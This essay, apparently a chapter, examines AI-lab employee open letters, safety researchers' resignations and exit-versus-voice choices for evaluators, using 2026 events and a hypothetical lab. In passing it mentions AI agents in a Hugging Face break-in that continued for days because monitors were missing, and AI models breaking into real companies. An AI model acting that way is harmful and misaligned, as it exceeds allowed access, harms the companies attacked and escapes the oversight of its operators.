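In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of those two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Early on, The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that the total approached 1,000 after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

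"Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2.

| | "We Will Not Be Divided" | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|
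| **Demand** | Keep refusing to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight | Support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development |
| **Who would have to act** | Google and OpenAI, the signatories' own employers | The US government |
| **Signatories** | Nearly 1,000, from two companies | 1,324, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller developers, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |
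| **Company response** | Altman told OpenAI's staff that it had the same two limits | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| **Result** | OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract in February, and Google signed one in April | The White House Accord, signed in September, sets no limit on speed |

The contracts alone don't prove that the February signatories failed, because they didn't ask their employers to refuse all military work. But Google's contract is hard to count as a success. It allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). By itself, that phrase sets no limits beyond those in the law. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, defended the deal despite the letter from more than 600 employees.

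OpenAI lost at least one senior person over the dispute, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work. Fortune (2026) also reported that employees of rival companies had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its legal fight with the Pentagon.

Google's staff won in 2018 but lost in 2026. One likely reason is that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to let the military use their models, so Google could expect a rival to take any work it refused.

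### How a joint letter answers the fear of acting alone

The February signatories argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. A company that refused alone might lose the contract without preventing either use, whereas a joint refusal would have left the Pentagon with fewer alternatives. Because employees at both companies signed, each company's leaders had some evidence that the other's leaders were under the same pressure. But xAI's staff weren't part of the effort, so the Pentagon would still have had a supplier if both companies had refused.

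The July statement describes the same problem on a larger scale, with each company and country under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote beside his signature that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab, in China and the United States, can see that the others also want to slow down. This matches the race models in which a lab will hold back only if it is fairly sure its rival will too. But employees can't commit their companies to anything, so their signatures are much weaker evidence than an inspection.

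A joint letter also protects its signers, since a manager can easily single out one critic but not three hundred. The first signatures are the hardest to get. Staff at Tern and its rival Kestrel could solve that by giving their names to a trusted outsider, who would publish the letter only once 100 people at each company had signed.

Some people will still want to stay anonymous. akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the first-day list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, even though several of their bosses had signed. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may just not have wanted calls from journalists.

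### What executive signatures add and take away

When a chief executive signs a letter, employees can sign much more safely, and politicians find it harder to dismiss the letter as the view of a few malcontents. Even so, most employees didn't sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff did. These percentages are rough because the headcounts come from LinkedIn. Anthropic's may be highest because Dario Amodei signed, or because people worried about AI tend to choose to work there.

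Executives, however, sign only what they can accept. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz also wanted a stronger statement, but thought it would have lost important signatures.

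The signatories disagreed with one another, even though the wording was cautious. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. So the signatures show that many insiders want the option to slow down, but not how many would use it.

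A joint letter also puts less pressure on executives when they sign it. Suppose Tern's chief executive signs a letter asking the government for rules on testing. If an evaluator signs it too, that won't restore the seven days Tern cut from the hacking test. To put pressure on Tern, the evaluator would need to ask for something the company could do by itself. Grace Atwood of Anthropic made this kind of request in her comment on the July statement, when she asked the industry to move more of its resources into safety research.

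### Three resignations

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which was trying to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had more to do.

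Leike knew how OpenAI treated his team, but outsiders can't easily check a claim about "culture". His charge gained support from a later Fortune report, cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI disbanded the team the month he left, and Leike joined Anthropic.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). In posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits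 over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he urged other employees to rethink their work.

Coxon mostly described what his colleagues believed and the pressures they worked under. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His account is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's practices had already slipped. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, not the three years reported in some headlines, and had spent the rest of that time at OpenAI.

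He left two months before his Anthropic equity vested, which gave people a reason to believe he was sincere. He kept his shares in OpenAI but criticised that company just as harshly. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune published on September 10. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

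David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to 凤凰网. He called the company's culture "broken". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought was unsuitable for building minds that could surpass human intelligence.

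Robinson wanted precautions like those at nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He cited repeated failures of safety controls across the industry as evidence. The Hugging Face break-in fits his argument well, since one missing layer, the monitors, let the agents carry on for days.

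OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. According to 630 KHOW, he added that it had paused training on its most advanced models until more safeguards were in place. But the pause followed a public accident, so it doesn't refute Robinson's claim that the company learns by trial and error, and may even support that claim.

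Some online critics suspected that both men were speaking up because they could afford to. One proposed that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they've sold. Disclosure would be useful, but a former employee who still owns shares usually loses money if people believe the warning, and one who has sold them all can still be right.

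These warnings are general, probably because confidentiality agreements usually still cover the schedule or test result that would prove them right.

### What happened afterwards

| Action | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff's protest over Project Maven, 2018 | Google didn't renew the contract | Strong, because staff had asked for exactly that |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel vested equity | Strong, although it took press coverage as well |
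| Leike's resignation | OpenAI disbanded his team | Some, since both of the team's leaders had just left |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | OpenAI and Google signed Pentagon contracts | No visible effect on either decision |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Weak evidence of persuasion, because OpenAI had helped shape the wording |
| Coxon's resignation | Lawmakers responded to his warning and invited him to testify | Strong for attention, weak for any change in the law |
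| Robinson's resignation | OpenAI pointed to its training pause | None, because OpenAI had paused training before he published |

In each of the two clearest successes, employees objected to one specific contract or clause that the company could drop without waiting for anyone else.

Coxon got far more attention than most people who resign. More than 100 million people saw his posts within about a day. Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify alongside representatives of the companies at an October 5 hearing on a package of AI bills (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times,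 2026).

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) went further, saying his letter had united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. This overstates the letter's effect, because Congress had also just seen AI models break into real companies. The main federal AI bills still haven't become law. The White House Accord came three weeks after Coxon's posts, but the break-ins could explain it just as well.

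The timing of a public warning probably matters a lot. In one week in February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned that "the world is in peril". His warning was about as alarming as Coxon's, but it came before the summer's accidents made such warnings easier to believe.

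### Leaving or staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to try voice first. Coxon followed that order, signing "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks before he resigned.

Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even after lorries began to compete with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. Public money protected it from the loss of income.

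Resignations can weaken a safety team in the same way. Suppose Tern's safety committee reviews a launch again only if at least three evaluators object in writing, and four of its twelve evaluators are willing to object. If two of those four resign and their replacements aren't willing, the committee will never review a launch again, even though Tern still has twelve evaluators. Kokotajlo described something similar at OpenAI after a series of safety researchers resigned. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about risks, and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish. He had already left by then, and OpenAI didn't respond.

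Staying also has dangers. Hirschman described officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the US government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and so found them easy to discount. Staff may also stay because they think Tern would be worse without them. That argument becomes more convincing as Tern becomes more reckless, so someone who relies on it may never leave.

Other things being equal, the case for leaving is stronger for people who build models than for people who check them. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his departure removed someone who was speeding up the race, while Robinson's removed someone who knew how the safety reports were made.

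Moving to a more careful rival can reduce the overall risk of an accident, but it depends on who moves. In the earlier two-lab example, a careful lab competed with one that skipped its tests. The careful lab had a 20% chance of winning, and the overall risk was 8.4%. If a group of leading researchers moved to the careful lab and raised its chance of winning to 30%, the overall risk would fall to 7.6%. But if those researchers had also restrained the careless lab, their departure might raise that lab's own accident risk from 10% to 12%, and the overall risk would then be 9%, higher than before they moved. In this example, the move lowers the overall risk only if the careless lab's own risk stays below about 11.1%.

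Leike's move to Anthropic could have had both effects, since OpenAI lost a senior critic and Anthropic gained an alignment researcher. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

Staff can sometimes speak out without resigning. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that one of them, apparently the company's alignment lead, admitted that it has no clear solution for aligning superintelligent AI. Speaking out may be harder at OpenAI since it dismissed three safety researchers in October. Joshua Achiam, who had left in July, said publicly that OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information the three had mishandled, which a current employee might have hesitated to say.

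The Tern evaluator would gain little by resigning now, because the record of late findings, which is the best evidence, would still be confidential. The case for leaving becomes stronger if raising the problem internally and reporting it to an authority both fail, or if the job starts to involve vouching for tests the evaluator considers inadequate.

It would help the evaluator to decide in advance when to resign, for example if the next model also gets only three days of testing. Otherwise each launch can seem not quite serious enough to leave over. Telling the manager about this condition might persuade Tern to restore the ten days. That works only if the evaluator would actually leave, so it's worth saving a few months' salary first.
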